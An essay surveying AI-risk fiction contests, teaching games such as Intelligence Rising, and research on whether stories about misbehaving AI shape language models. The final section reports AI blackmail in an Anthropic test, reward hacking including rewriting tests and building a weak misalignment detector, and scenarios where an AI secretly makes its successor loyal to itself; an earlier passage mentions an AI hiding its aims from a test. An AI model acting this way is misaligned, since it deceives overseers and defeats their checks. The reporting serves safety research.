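In January 2022, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI and nuclear weapons, opened a contest with a much tighter brief. Entrants had to invent a world set in 2045 and describe how it came about. *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes* fixed the year and six facts about it:

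- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, has existed for at least five years.
- Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another.
- The United States, the European Union and China have kept an uneasy balance of power.
- India, Africa and South America are quickly becoming major players.
- No major war or other global catastrophe has happened.
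- The world is not dystopian, and the future looks bright.

Each entry needed a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one statistic per year. Entrants also had to write two stories of 750 to 1,000 words about a day in somebody's life, make a picture, video or piece of music, and answer 13 questions. For one question, they had to explain in fewer than 250 words how their world had kept AGI safe.

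FLI wanted to counter the dystopias in films and the news. It also hoped for policy ideas, new collaborators and better ways to talk about AI. It worried that vivid pictures of disaster make people react to the possibility of a bad outcome, however unlikely, and turn against the technology altogether. Communicators usually pair a warning with something positive, but FLI thought too few people had worked out what a good future with AGI would contain.

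Many commenters on the announcement thought the rules contradicted each other. If AGI leads to far more capable machines within a couple of years, then five years later there would be no familiar balance of power left to describe. A commenter called Rohin defended the rules with some arithmetic. He started from a common definition of a gradual transition, in which the world economy doubles over eight years before it ever doubles in two. Doubling in eight years takes annual growth of

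2^(1/8) − 1 ≈ 9%

If growth reaches 9% halfway through those eight years, and the AI of that moment counts as AGI, four years of the slower doubling remain. The two-year doubling must then happen before anything more extreme does. That makes six years, just enough to satisfy FLI's rules. Critics replied that such fast growth would upset world politics anyway.

### How the rules shaped "To Light"

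Mako Yass, a programmer in Auckland, entered because of this argument. He told FLI's podcast *Imagine a World* that people had made a good case that the task was impossible, but he saw holes in it. His entry, "To Light", won the $20,000 first prize.

In his world, researchers learn to read an AI's predictions directly and use them to check what would happen if they released it. When a system predicts human extinction, the researchers show world leaders the prediction. The fright leads to a global alliance that every advanced AI laboratory has to join, and the alliance builds a safe AGI. By 2045, dove-shaped drones hand out Brightmoss, a pill that cures most diseases and greatly extends life. Everyone owns an equal share of humanity's future resources, and some people have moved into orbit around the Sun.

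FLI had ruled out war and catastrophe, so Yass took his conflict from people who refuse the pill. He set one of his two stories in a community that believes a rumour likening Brightmoss to a flesh-eating fungus. He wasn't sure this had worked, and he told the interviewer he had never made it clear that very few people in his world live like that.

Before the results came out, Yass published a long list of doubts in *Appendix to a safe path* (2022). He admitted that he had left out some of the worst risks because he thought them "irresponsible to discuss in outward-facing media". The most important was that an AI might expect the test and build a harmless-seeming mind to answer the questions while hiding its real aims. He had noticed this problem while writing but set it aside to finish in time, and he didn't know how to solve it.

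The format caused other oddities. Yass had worked out a detailed technical plan, but he had so little room to explain it that he expected many readers to take it as a symbol of whatever researchers end up doing. To fill the timeline, he had to make forecasts "in haste, in jest, out of tact, or in error". In one entry, negotiators need only a week of relaxed discussion to settle how to weigh the wishes of everyone on Earth. He couldn't reread this line without laughing, but he had kept it because he hoped that predicting agreement would encourage it. FLI's end date also became part of the plot. His characters fear that their world is a simulation about to shut down, and the timeline stops at the end of 2045.

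Michael Vassar, a former president of the Singularity Institute, led a team that won a third prize with "Hall of Mirrors". In it, the only AGI is locked away at DeepMind while weaker systems split humanity into separate media bubbles. Vassar told FLI's podcast that he guessed AGI would actually arrive more slowly than in the story. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to come even that fast and for people to handle it well enough to survive. He also cut an episode in which comedians take over the American government after a rigged election, because a teammate found it too political.

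### Playing on easy mode

The sharpest criticism of the brief came from a commenter who was apparently Daniel Kokotajlo, three years before he led the team behind *AI 2027*. He argued that how well things go depends partly on facts nobody can change, such as how hard alignment is, and that writers who need a happy ending will set all of those facts to "easy mode". He did not object to hopeful stories themselves.

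He compared it to asking, in January 2020, for optimistic stories about the new coronavirus. In the stories, the virus would be less infectious and less deadly than the real one, and masks and vaccines would work better. A government that based its plans on them might order lockdowns harsh enough to hurt people but too mild to stop the disease. He wanted FLI to tell contestants to keep the background realistic and reach the good ending through people's actions, however difficult. FLI agreed that success through effort was more interesting than success through luck, and said it would consider changing the rules.

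Another critic, Czynski, thought the whole project harmful and close to propaganda. Czynski argued that if a good future would frighten people today, asking only for familiar, reassuring ones was asking for lies. Czynski also objected to taking policy ideas from fiction, which FLI openly intended to do. Several of FLI's policy projects had begun at a similar event in 2019.

Jackson Wagner, who later entered the contest, was evidently its main defender in the comments. He argued that a specific, unlikely story is a good way to describe a goal. A plan to build a private rocket, win NASA contracts and use the profits to colonise Mars would once have sounded like science fiction too. He later admitted that his own entry made some things too easy, since its governments adopt prediction markets, where people bet on future events, with almost no effort. He hoped the story would inspire people to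 work on getting such markets adopted.

Kokotajlo was right about the danger of using such stories to make policy, and Yass's appendix is the best evidence for it. Yass left out the difficulty that could make his plan fail, so a policymaker who read only the winning entry would not learn the plan's main weakness. This objection matters less if the aim is to show readers a future worth wanting. But then it matters whose wants count, and a writer on a University of Bristol blog asks for whom the future of 2045 is supposed to be hopeful.

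### From hope to warnings

FLI soon applied the idea to television. *FLI June 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced a scriptwriting contest with the Writers Guild of America East and Hollywood, Health & Society, which advises screenwriters. Entrants had to write the first episode of a series set in a future that most people would like to live in.

Two years later, FLI asked for the opposite. *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered prizes for creative works that teach people about superintelligence and its risks. It accepted fiction and video games as well as videos and infographics, and FLI gave entrants a reading list. In the meantime, ChatGPT had come out, and FLI had published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems. The change in FLI's campaigning seems to explain the new brief better than any discovery about which stories work.

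| Contest | Who paid or organised | Prizes | Brief | Entries | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing Contest, 2021 | CEA and Owen Cotton-Barratt | $24,000, after a tie for second place | Short stories and creative nonfiction that lead readers to effective altruism | — | "The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing", by atb |
| Worldbuilding Contest, 2022 | FLI | Up to $70,000 in the published list | A hopeful 2045 with AGI | 144 teams | "To Light", by Mako Yass |
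| AI Fables, 2023 | Organised by Daystar Eld, a judge in 2021 | $1,500 for first place, $1,000 for second | Short fables about AI | 33 to 40 | "The King and the Golem", by Richard Ngo |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | FLI | $70,000 | Creative works on the risks of superintelligence | Over 180 | *Writing Doom*, a film by Suzy Shepherd |

*Writing Doom* is partly about the problem its sponsor set. A group of television writers have to make a superintelligent AI the villain of their next series, and they argue about why it would want to harm anybody. This lets Shepherd give the objections to characters who have a professional reason to raise them.

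The AI Fables organisers also held a writing retreat, where participants wrote about 21 more stories and scripts, according to *AI Fables Writing Contest Winners*. Ngo's winning fable is about how hard it is to justify trusting anything, and the downsides of trusting nothing.

Money is still available. FLI now pays online creators to explain AI through its Digital Media Accelerator, and it has run another contest, Keep The Future Human, whose entrants were supposed to spread the slogan in its title. The Foresight Institute, a technology charity in San Francisco, has run a contest for worlds set in 2045. Its Existential Hope programme apparently offered $10,000 in 2026 for worlds in which "AI has gone right", with a deadline at the end of June.

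### What the prizes bought

None of the winning stories has found anything like HPMOR's audience. On one podcast host, FLI's interview with Yass shows 78 plays, and the one with Vassar shows 31. These figures leave out other platforms, and playing an interview isn't the same as reading the entry. By the start of 2014, HPMOR had at least 15 million page views and 101 chapters, so if every reader had read every chapter once, the number of readers would be

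15,000,000 ÷ 101 ≈ 149,000

Even if Yass's true audience was a hundred times the count on that host, HPMOR's would still be about 19 times larger. Later writers have also made more use of the unpaid stories. Dozens of posts link to *That Alien Message*, while "To Light" seems to be rarely mentioned outside FLI's own pages and the forums where people discussed the contest.

Votes on the EA Forum suggest that the judges didn't always chowhat readers liked best. At one count on the forum's *Creative Writing Contest* page, "All the People You Could Come to Love", which won nothing, had 71 points, while the three second-prize winners had between 39 and 55. "The Reset Button", which got a $250 honourable mention, had 108. Gertler's announcement of the contest had more than any of them, at 149.

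Supporters of contests can answer that HPMOR was a rare piece of luck and that prizes buy more attempts. How far this helps depends on how rare. The three contests with published counts attracted about 360 entries. If each entry had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming as popular as HPMOR, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − 0.999^360 ≈ 0.30, or 30%

But HPMOR had more reviews than any of the 500,000 other Harry Potter stories on its site. If the odds are closer to 1 in 500,000, then 360 attempts have a 0.07% chance of matching it. Contest entrants know more about AI than most fan fiction writers, which should improve their odds, but they write stories to be read in one sitting, while Yudkowsky kept his readers coming back for five years. Paying a writer who already has an audience to keep writing might work better. MIRI did this when it gave Yudkowsky time to finish HPMOR.

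Most entrants probably didn't take part for the money either. FLI's listed prizes come to less than $490 per team, which is poor pay for a timeline, two stories, 13 answers and a work of art. CEA's $10,000 was a better incentive, since a 5,000-word story earns $400 at 8 cents a word, the minimum that the main association of American science fiction writers has counted as a professional rate.

### Who wins

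FLI hoped to find collaborators outside its existing network, but many of the top prizes went to people already in or near the field. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) reports that one second prize went to a team from two Cambridge centres that study AI and threats to humanity. The other went to "Peace Through Prophecy", which FLI says Wagner made with Diana Gurvich and Holly Oatley. Wagner had already won $3,000 in CEA's contest. Vassar had run the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. In AI Fables, first prize went to an alignment researcher and second to Wales, who had judged the 2021 contest.

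The winners' ideas were also familiar. Prediction markets, a favourite cause of rationalists, are central to both Wagner's world and "Cities of Orare", which won the contest described in Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*.

This looks like sponsors rewarding people who agree with them, but it could also mean that insiders write better answers to questions about AGI. FLI's finalists were more varied. *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest* describes a Kenyan team's "digital nations" and a left-wing comic in which AI lets people talk to animals. A sponsor could test the two explanations by having outsiders rank the entries without knowing who wrote them and comparing their ranking with its own.

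### Fiction with a palpable design

John Keats wrote in 1818 that people hate poetry that has "a palpable design upon us". Psychologists have since tested a version of his claim. They use the term "reactance" for the urge to resist somebody who seems to be telling you what to think, and according to one theory, stories persuade because they don't provoke it.

Emily Moyer-Gusé and Robin Nabi (2010) showed students either a teenage television drama or a factual programme about the difficulties of an unplanned pregnancy. Students saw the drama as less intended to persuade, and those who saw less intent felt less reactance. But viewers more absorbed in the drama argued with it more, the opposite of what Moyer-Gusé and Nabi expected and of what Green and Brock had found in readers. Chelsea Ratcliff and Ye Sun (2020) combined the results of such experiments and found that stories provoke somewhat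 less resistance than other messages.

If stories have an advantage partly because people don't notice the persuasion, pointing it out should reduce that advantage. Research on advertising supports this. Martin Eisend and colleagues (2020) combined studies of sponsored articles, videos and posts, and found that a notice about the sponsor made people more aware that they were seeing advertising and less favourable to the brand. A story on a contest website carries much the same notice, because the sponsor's name and purpose are at the top of the page. However, a charity warning about AI isn't selling anything, so readers may forgive it more easily than they would a soft drinks company.

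Fiction can be effective even when its intent is obvious. The Ugandan health podcast worked even though it explained its lessons outright, and Jeff Kaufman enjoyed HPMOR despite noticing the preaching. WSCFriedman, the writer who had worried about reprint rights, cited *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel against slavery. Stowe was open about her purpose, and an abolitionist newspaper paid her for the serial, yet the novel became one of the best-selling of its century. James Baldwin later called it "a very bad novel", and many critics share his objection to its sentimentality. Fiction with a message may therefore be poor, as its detractors say, and still influence readers.

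A more serious problem with commissioned fiction is that the sponsor decides the conclusion in advance. Stowe and Yudkowsky chose their own messages and could develop them as the plot required. FLI's 2022 entrants knew that humanity had to come through safely, and those who entered Keep The Future Human were given the conclusion at the start. A writer who discovers halfway through that the conclusion doesn't follow has to hide the problem, as Yass did, or withdraw.

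### What sponsors have counted

No sponsor seems to have published a count of people who took up alignment research or other AI work because of a commissioned story. FLI's *Worldbuilding competition* page instead lists the number of entrants, 352 people in 144 teams from 44 countries. Gertler's model was a story with a note at the end sending readers to a course, so CEA could easily have measured a first step by giving each story its own sign-up link. But Gertler no longer worked at CEA when he announced the winners, and he left any further plans to his successor. One commenter offered to help pay for audio versions, citing HPMOR's success at outreach, but hadn't checked how many people HPMOR's own podcast had brought in.

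Sponsors may also have overlooked the effect of commissioned fiction on its writers. In an experiment by Irving Janis and Bert King (1954), students took turns giving a talk in favour of an assigned position while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers came to agree with the position more than the listeners did. An entrant who spends weeks explaining how AGI stayed safe may likewise change more than anyone who reads the entry. But entering doesn't guarantee this, since Wagner noticed that many of his fellow contestants didn't seem to realise alignment was difficult. FLI could look for such changes by asking its 352 entrants what they have worked on since.

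## Games built on purpose to teach AI risk

Charities paid for stories about AI, and researchers built games for much the same purpose. In January 2018, three months after *Universal Paperclips* came out, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a mod (an add-on that changes a game's rules) for *Civilization V*, in which the player leads a nation from ancient times to the space age. According to Gamereactor's *Postapocalyptic AI mod will wipe out humans in Civilization V*, the Israeli developer Shai Shapira made the mod with guidance from Shahar Avin, a researcher at CSER.

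A *Civilization* player can normally win through science by building a spaceship and leaving Earth. In the mod, AI research replaces the spaceship, according to Quarter to Three's *This Civilization V mod is a product of the University of Cambridge*. AI brings benefits at first, and the nation that develops superintelligence masters science. Meanwhile, the risk of a rogue AI grows, and only safety research reduces it. If too little safety research has been done, the AI destroys humanity and the player loses at once.

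In MIT Technology Review's *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, Avin said he wanted to test CSER's grasp of the concepts and see how players would respond. The mod was also meant to reach the public, but CSER doesn't seem to have published how many people played it or what they did. The mod was less likely to spread than Lantz's paperclip game, because players needed a copy of *Civilization V*, while anyone with a browser could play Lantz's game. In the mod, a player who spends enough on safety will be fine, but real researchers don't know how much would be enough, or whether money is what they lack.

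### Two years in an afternoon

Avin was also developing a group game. In July 2017 he tested an AI role-play with two researchers at Oxford, one of them Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later added money to CEA's story contest. The early sessions had hardly any rules. Players chose their own roles and did whatever they could think of, and a facilitator decided what happened. The Long-Term Future Fund supported the project, which became *Intelligence Rising*.

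Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, justify role play with research on forecasting. People who try to imagine themselves in somebody else's position are bad at predicting what the two sides in a conflict will do, while groups who act out the conflict do much better. However, those researchers could check the predictions against what the real parties had decided, and nobody can do that yet for a race to superintelligence.

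A typical game has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has a budget, some capacity for AI research and three kinds of power, which the designers call soft, hard and cyber. A turn covers two years.

First the teams negotiate, in public or in private. Each team then chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players invent, and divides its research capacity among projects. It can keep either choice secret. In one turn, the American team might offer more visas to AI researchers while Alphabet opens laboratories in Europe and Africa. Tencent might start a secret project, and China might secretly order a cyber operation to copy Alphabet's research. No team knows what the others have committed to until the facilitator resolves all the choices at once.

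Dice settle whatever is uncertain. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it had put into a project. If a project needed at least one six, for example, a team with a single die would succeed 17% of the time and a team with eight dice

1 − (5/6)^8 ≈ 77%

of the time, so it is easy to see why teams poach each other's researchers. The facilitator then describes the new state of the world, including problems that the latest products have caused. A score for global stability starts at 7 out of 10. Every second turn there is an American election, which the facilitator also decides with dice, taking account of things like unemployment and foreign interference.

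The top level of the technology tree is "radically transformative AI", the designers' term for systems that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team reaches this level, the facilitator asks whether it wants to deploy its system. If it does, a dice roll helps decide whether the system is safe. When several teams deploy in the same turn, each rolls separately, and a single failure means the game ends badly for everyone. If three teams each had an 80% chance of deploying a safe system, all three would succeed only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

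Afterwards the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, told Axios that they had spent a lot of time trying to shorten it and "it just doesn't work". But one person who had played the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, and a similar 90-minute game thought they had learned about as much from the shorter one.

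### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. The companies in these games nearly always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put off their own safety research until the end. Somebody stole AI secrets in almost every game. In quite a few, the side that was losing the race attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. Stability might fall from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

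Teams rarely made treaties. When they did agree to slow down or build the AI together, the facilitator could privately ask each team whether it was keeping its word, and usually at least one was not. Microsoft, for example, might sign a treaty against risky research and secretly continue it.

Most strikingly, no team ever delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered the choice of waiting in almost every game. Many players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and five of the games took place at effective altruism conferences. Outcomes were better when players cooperated early or agreed to pause before anyone reached the top level, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution may be less realistic.

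Their account of what players learned is more tentative, and rests on impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. In the first turns, particularly in games played before ChatGPT came out, players mostly worried about privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms. By the end they were worrying about catastrophe. The facilitators also thought that players became humbler about strategy after other teams wrecked their plans, and more willing to discuss very large changes from AI at work. In 2024 the designers promised a separate study based on surveys and interviews, which doesn't seem to have appeared.

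Players of a different AI game, interviewed for a blog post by HvA, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences, called the game chaotic. One remarked on how easily morals slide when there are material goals to achieve, which a player of *Universal Paperclips* might also say.

### Rules that produce the lesson

Some of these findings were in the rules from the start. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies outpace governments in most games, but they also explain that they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. A government that gets two policy actions every two years is bound to look slow. The designers also deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected it to be, so that players would conclude it might be faster than they had thought. (Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than to their own forecasts.)

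The teams' refusal to delay is better evidence, because the rules allowed them to wait. But players know the game will end in the afternoon, and a team that waits on the last turn may not win. Players have also been told to act as a company would, so their choices may reflect what they believe about companies rather than what they would do themselves. A designer could separate these explanations by telling some groups there might be another turn, or by letting a team win without deploying.

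The same three people designed the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' actions and wrote up the results. They filled in a report form for only 17 of the 43 games and relied on client reports and memory for the rest. They acknowledge nearly all of this, and they had a fourth researcher collect their answers separately before they compared them.

The facilitators were less careful in drawing conclusions about China. Players on the Chinese team tended to put more effort into safety than the companies did, and at least as much as the American government. The facilitators say this is partly why they have become more accepting of the idea that China might win the race, provided a treaty protects the independence of Western countries. But most players were young, educated people from Europe and North America, and none of the 35 games with a recorded location took place in China. The facilitators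 had also noticed that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles. These players' choices are weak evidence of how China would act, and drawing conclusions from them comes close to the mistake that Yudkowsky called generalising from fictional evidence.

The exercise that Daniel Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project designed has a similar problem. It is based on *AI 2027*, a scenario whose writers say they held roughly 25 tabletop exercises while developing it. Other groups now play the exercise, so players who find the scenario's events plausible are partly agreeing with earlier players. In *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, the game begins in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Participants play the company's leaders, its safety team, the American government, China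 and others, and the game advances month by month. One European group allowed about ten minutes for each month of the game.

A game's outcome depends heavily on its starting point. *Reflections from an AI Futures TTX* describes a version the writer had played earlier, in which the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the writer expected the real one to be. In that version, the government led an international agreement to pause.

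### Inside the machine or across the table

*Universal Paperclips* and these exercises teach different parts of the problem. The paperclip player learns why a machine with a harmless goal would gather resources and deceive its supervisors, but never learns why the supervisors built it or whether a rival company was about to build another. In *Intelligence Rising*, the players are the supervisors, and they learn why people who know the danger might go ahead anyway. They don't learn about the machine's motives, because the game replaces those with a dice roll.

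Some designers have built games to teach people about AI risk. In April 2026 Philip Harker, a freelance marketer staying at a writers' residency in Berkeley, played *The Endgame*, in which about 40 people formed teams such as "xAI", "China" and "The Public". One team played "The AI". Harker liked the idea but thought it wasn't really a game, because nothing limited what a team could do. For example, his team could simply announce that it had built a chip factory in Texas.

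*Introducing "The Commons Problem"* (Harker, 2026) describes a replacement game for 30 to 60 players, who divide into 21 factions, including investors and chip makers, and play five rounds. Laboratories need computing power to train and run models, governments need influence to make policy, and chip firms need factories. Any number of factions can win by meeting their own goals, but everybody loses if the players trigger the catastrophe in the organisers' secret scenario.

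Harker left out the AI team because, he explains, nobody knows what goals such a machine would have, so he couldn't write them. The organisers control the AI instead. Lantz avoided this problem by giving his machine Bostrom's arbitrary goal. That works for a thought experiment, but it would be a strange assumption in an exercise meant to help people prepare for real events. The first public test of *The Commons Problem* is due in Toronto on 17 October 2026, so there are no results yet.

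A solo game about policy also loses the negotiation between countries. *AI Governance Strategy Builder*, a recent browser game that its author began as a small side project, is played on a page titled *AI Governance Strategy Game*. The player chooses institutions, regulations and technical controls, then sees whether humanity survives. One reader spent all their political capital and $124 billion of play money. The game is a quick way to learn which policies people have proposed, but the player controls the whole world's resources and so never has to persuade China to agree. In contrast, one person who had played an AI Futures exercise wanted to play again to see whether China could win by pressing for a deal earlier.

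### Who plays, and what they do next

If an average game had 10 players and each of the five conference sessions had 40, the 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* reached

38 × 10 + 5 × 40 = 580 people

in almost four years. *Universal Paperclips* reached hundreds of times as many in its first 11 days. This isn't a failure, because the designers wanted particular people. CSER's *Intelligence Rising* describes the game as a way for decision-makers to test their assumptions, and players' briefing slides, Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, tell them they have been invited for their background in developing or regulating AI. RAND, an American research institute that advises governments, has a similar audience. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, it has run hundreds of simulations to prepare policymakers, industry leaders and academics for a crisis.

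Such games can hardly be a route into AI work for most of their players. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players already worked in AI development or governance or were training to. In 15 games, more than half the players were in training, so those trainees had chosen the field before playing. The game might still have influenced which part of the field they chose.

*Intelligence Rising* seems more likely to lead people to policy than to technical research. Players spend the afternoon on treaties, spying and elections, and alignment appears as a set of technologies to pay for. *Universal Paperclips* raises a technical question more directly, since a player may wonder how anyone could have detected the machine's real goal. These are guesses based on what the games contain. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that players with technical backgrounds concentrated on research breakthroughs,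 while those from policy or business focused on governance and markets, which suggests that people may mostly pursue interests they already had.

Harker himself is the clearest case of someone changing direction. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, his post about *The Endgame*, he wrote that a month earlier he hadn't fully understood how serious the AI safety problem was. By October he was working close to full-time on *The Commons Problem*, with a grant that BlueDot Impact had approved in 36 hours. He gives several reasons besides the game, including his growing anxiety about AI, a wish for a long project and the amount of philanthropic money available. He went into making games about AI governance, not into technical research or policy work.

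He hopes other people who like war games will start thinking seriously about AI as he did. That group may be fairly small. More in Common's *Countering disinformation through games* (2026) found that openly educational games about disinformation have limited appeal. An AI governance exercise that takes most of a Saturday is unlikely to do much better with the general public.

University courses would be a good place to test whether the games affect career choices, since seven of the 43 sessions were already part of courses and the students hadn't necessarily chosen a career. A lecturer could randomly assign half a class to play and half to discuss the same material, then ask all the students two years later what they were working on.

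## Whether stories about dangerous AI change the systems trained on them

Companies train language models to predict the next word in large amounts of text, much of it from the public internet. Some of that text is fiction about dangerous AI, so a model may learn how AIs usually behave from stories that people wrote as warnings.

Alex Turner came to alignment through HPMOR and now works at Google DeepMind. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), he suggested that learning to predict text about AIs with bad goals makes a model more likely to act as if it had bad goals itself. Branwen had already used a similar idea in fiction, where HQU turns dangerous after reading about Clippy. But HQU calculates that being Clippy might benefit it, whereas the model Turner describes would be continuing a familiar pattern. Turner told Transformer, for its article *Why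 AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

For stories about dangerous AI to change how a model behaves, they have to be in its training text, and the model has to connect them with itself when a user addresses it as an AI. That connection also has to survive post-training, the later stage in which a company trains the model to be a helpful and harmless assistant.

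The stories are almost certainly in the text. Aaron Silverbook, in *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, guessed that a training set of a trillion words contains about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in roughly 70% of it. That would be

700,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000,000 = 0.07% of the whole

### Documents about cheating

Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had already tested whether a model connects what it learns about an AI with its own behaviour. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, they studied reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score by cheating. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two large collections of documents, one about a world where Claude often cheats and one about a world where it never does. The documents discussed cheating but gave no examples of it. They then trained several models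 further on one collection or the other.

The largest model's rate of cheating rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of answers after the first collection and fell to 3.5% after the second. Anthropic's Haiku model changed similarly, but one other model showed no increase, and Hu and colleagues couldn't explain why. The changes suggest that a model can pick up behaviour from descriptions of what similar AIs do.

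Realistic post-training removed most of the harm. The most blatant kind of cheating, in which a model rewrites the test meant to check its code, was already rare at 0.09% of attempts and fell to about zero. Some slight increases in subtler cheating remained. In a further experiment, the team first used post-training to reduce all the models' interest in rewards to very low levels, then put them in a toy setting that encouraged cheating. The models that had seen the documents about a cheating Claude became substantially more interested in rewards than the others. Post-training may therefore hide a tendency that later training can bring back.

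The team used far more text on one subject than a model would normally see. The first collection had about 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the models were trained on it three times. The documents also named Claude and described its behavior directly, while a model trained on a novel would have to infer any connection between a fictional computer and itself.

### Models trained from scratch

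In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) controlled the text that models were trained on from the beginning. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary text. For another, the team replaced about 9% of the text to remove nearly everything about AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. Others were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high. The documents ranged from research papers and news articles to science fiction and film summaries.

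The team then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two options, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, taken from *AI 2027*, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned option. For the last column, the team also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
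|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 34% |
| Nearly all removed | 31% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Good behaviour added only at the end | 1% | 9% |

A model that guessed at random would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% isn't very alarming. Tice and colleagues also kept back about 1,500 questions for which they had written no documents. On those, the model with bad behaviour added throughout scored 40%, the same as the ordinary model, and after post-training it did better. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it.

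The results were worse when the team added the bad examples in a short final stage, where they made up half the text. Post-training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. The good examples had the largest lasting effect, and they also worked on held-out questions, where the rate fell from 40% to 6% before post-training. They lowered the models' scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

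None of this evidence isolates the effect of fiction. The filter removed news and safety research along with the stories, and the added documents mixed science fiction with other material. The amount added was also large, since 1% is about 14 times Silverbook's guess for the share of stories about misbehaving AI. A small share could still matter, because a model predicting what an AI will do presumably relies more on text about AI than on unrelated text, but this is an argument rather than a measured result.

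A better test would remove only the fiction. Nobody seems to have published one, although it needn't be very expensive. Each of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly $40,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. They could afford only one run of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results would vary by chance.

### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

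The best-known case of AI misbehaviour is a test in which Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose an engineer's affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic think that Claude treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned before post-training about how AIs behave. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), they wrote that it had "most likely" learned this from science fiction.

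The press stated the claim more firmly, as in the Euronews report by Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. On 3 October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected one of its articles, which had treated science fiction as the proven cause.

Kutasov and colleagues have evidence that Claude's expectations about AIs affect its behavior. In a similar test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Post-training had apparently taught it how Claude should act but done less to change its idea of how other AIs act.

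The researchers also added a large set of documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, plus stories about admirable AIs, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another experiment, they added about 12,000 stories, many of them about ordinary situations such as a difficult conversation with a user. These stories reduced bad behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test. The benefit of the documents about Claude's principles lasted when they later put models through reinforcement learning.

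These experiments show that good stories can help, but they don't show that stories about evil robots caused the problem, because Kutasov and colleagues never trained a model without those stories. They also reduced bad behaviour without using fiction. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised people facing ethical dilemmas lowered the average rate of bad behaviour on three tests from 22% to about 1%.

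Anthropic itself puts most of the blame on post-training. When it trained Claude 4, nearly all its safety examples were ordinary chats, and almost none showed an AI using tools such as email on its own. Because of that gap, Claude had to fall back on something else, which may have been fiction. The fiction need not have been about AI, since a model could learn from any thriller that when an affair comes up early in the plot, somebody will use it.

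Bad behaviour can also begin during later training, so a company that removed every story about evil robots from its data would still have to deal with it. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking in which a model deliberately built a weak tool for detecting misalignment. Further training made the model behave well in conversation but not when it was programming.

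### Five thousand novels for $5,000

Scott Alexander and his colleagues on *AI 2027* were sceptical of Turner's idea. They ended a blog post about it by saying that, if it were true, somebody could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. Alexander meant this as a joke, but Silverbook, who was setting up a publisher of AI-written fiction, offered to do it. In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander announced a $5,000 grant to Silverbook for computing, which is about a dollar a novel and far less than sponsors paid for stories meant for people. He wrote that Silverbook and a cofounder had made the offer "on the off chance that this helps", and that it still wasn't settled how to get the novels into training data.

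Silverbook didn't expect much. On his grant page, he wrote that any plan that depends on the internet being nice "is already doomed". But he estimated that doubling the amount of fiction about good AI would take only about 3,000 books, at a little over $2 each.

His first report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, explains how he made the novels. AI models are bad at ending stories at the right point, so he gave them existing plots, such as *Huckleberry Finn*'s, and had them add a friendly AI that never turns evil. Readers of Alexander's blog sent in about 200 plots, but most weren't detailed enough for the models to follow.

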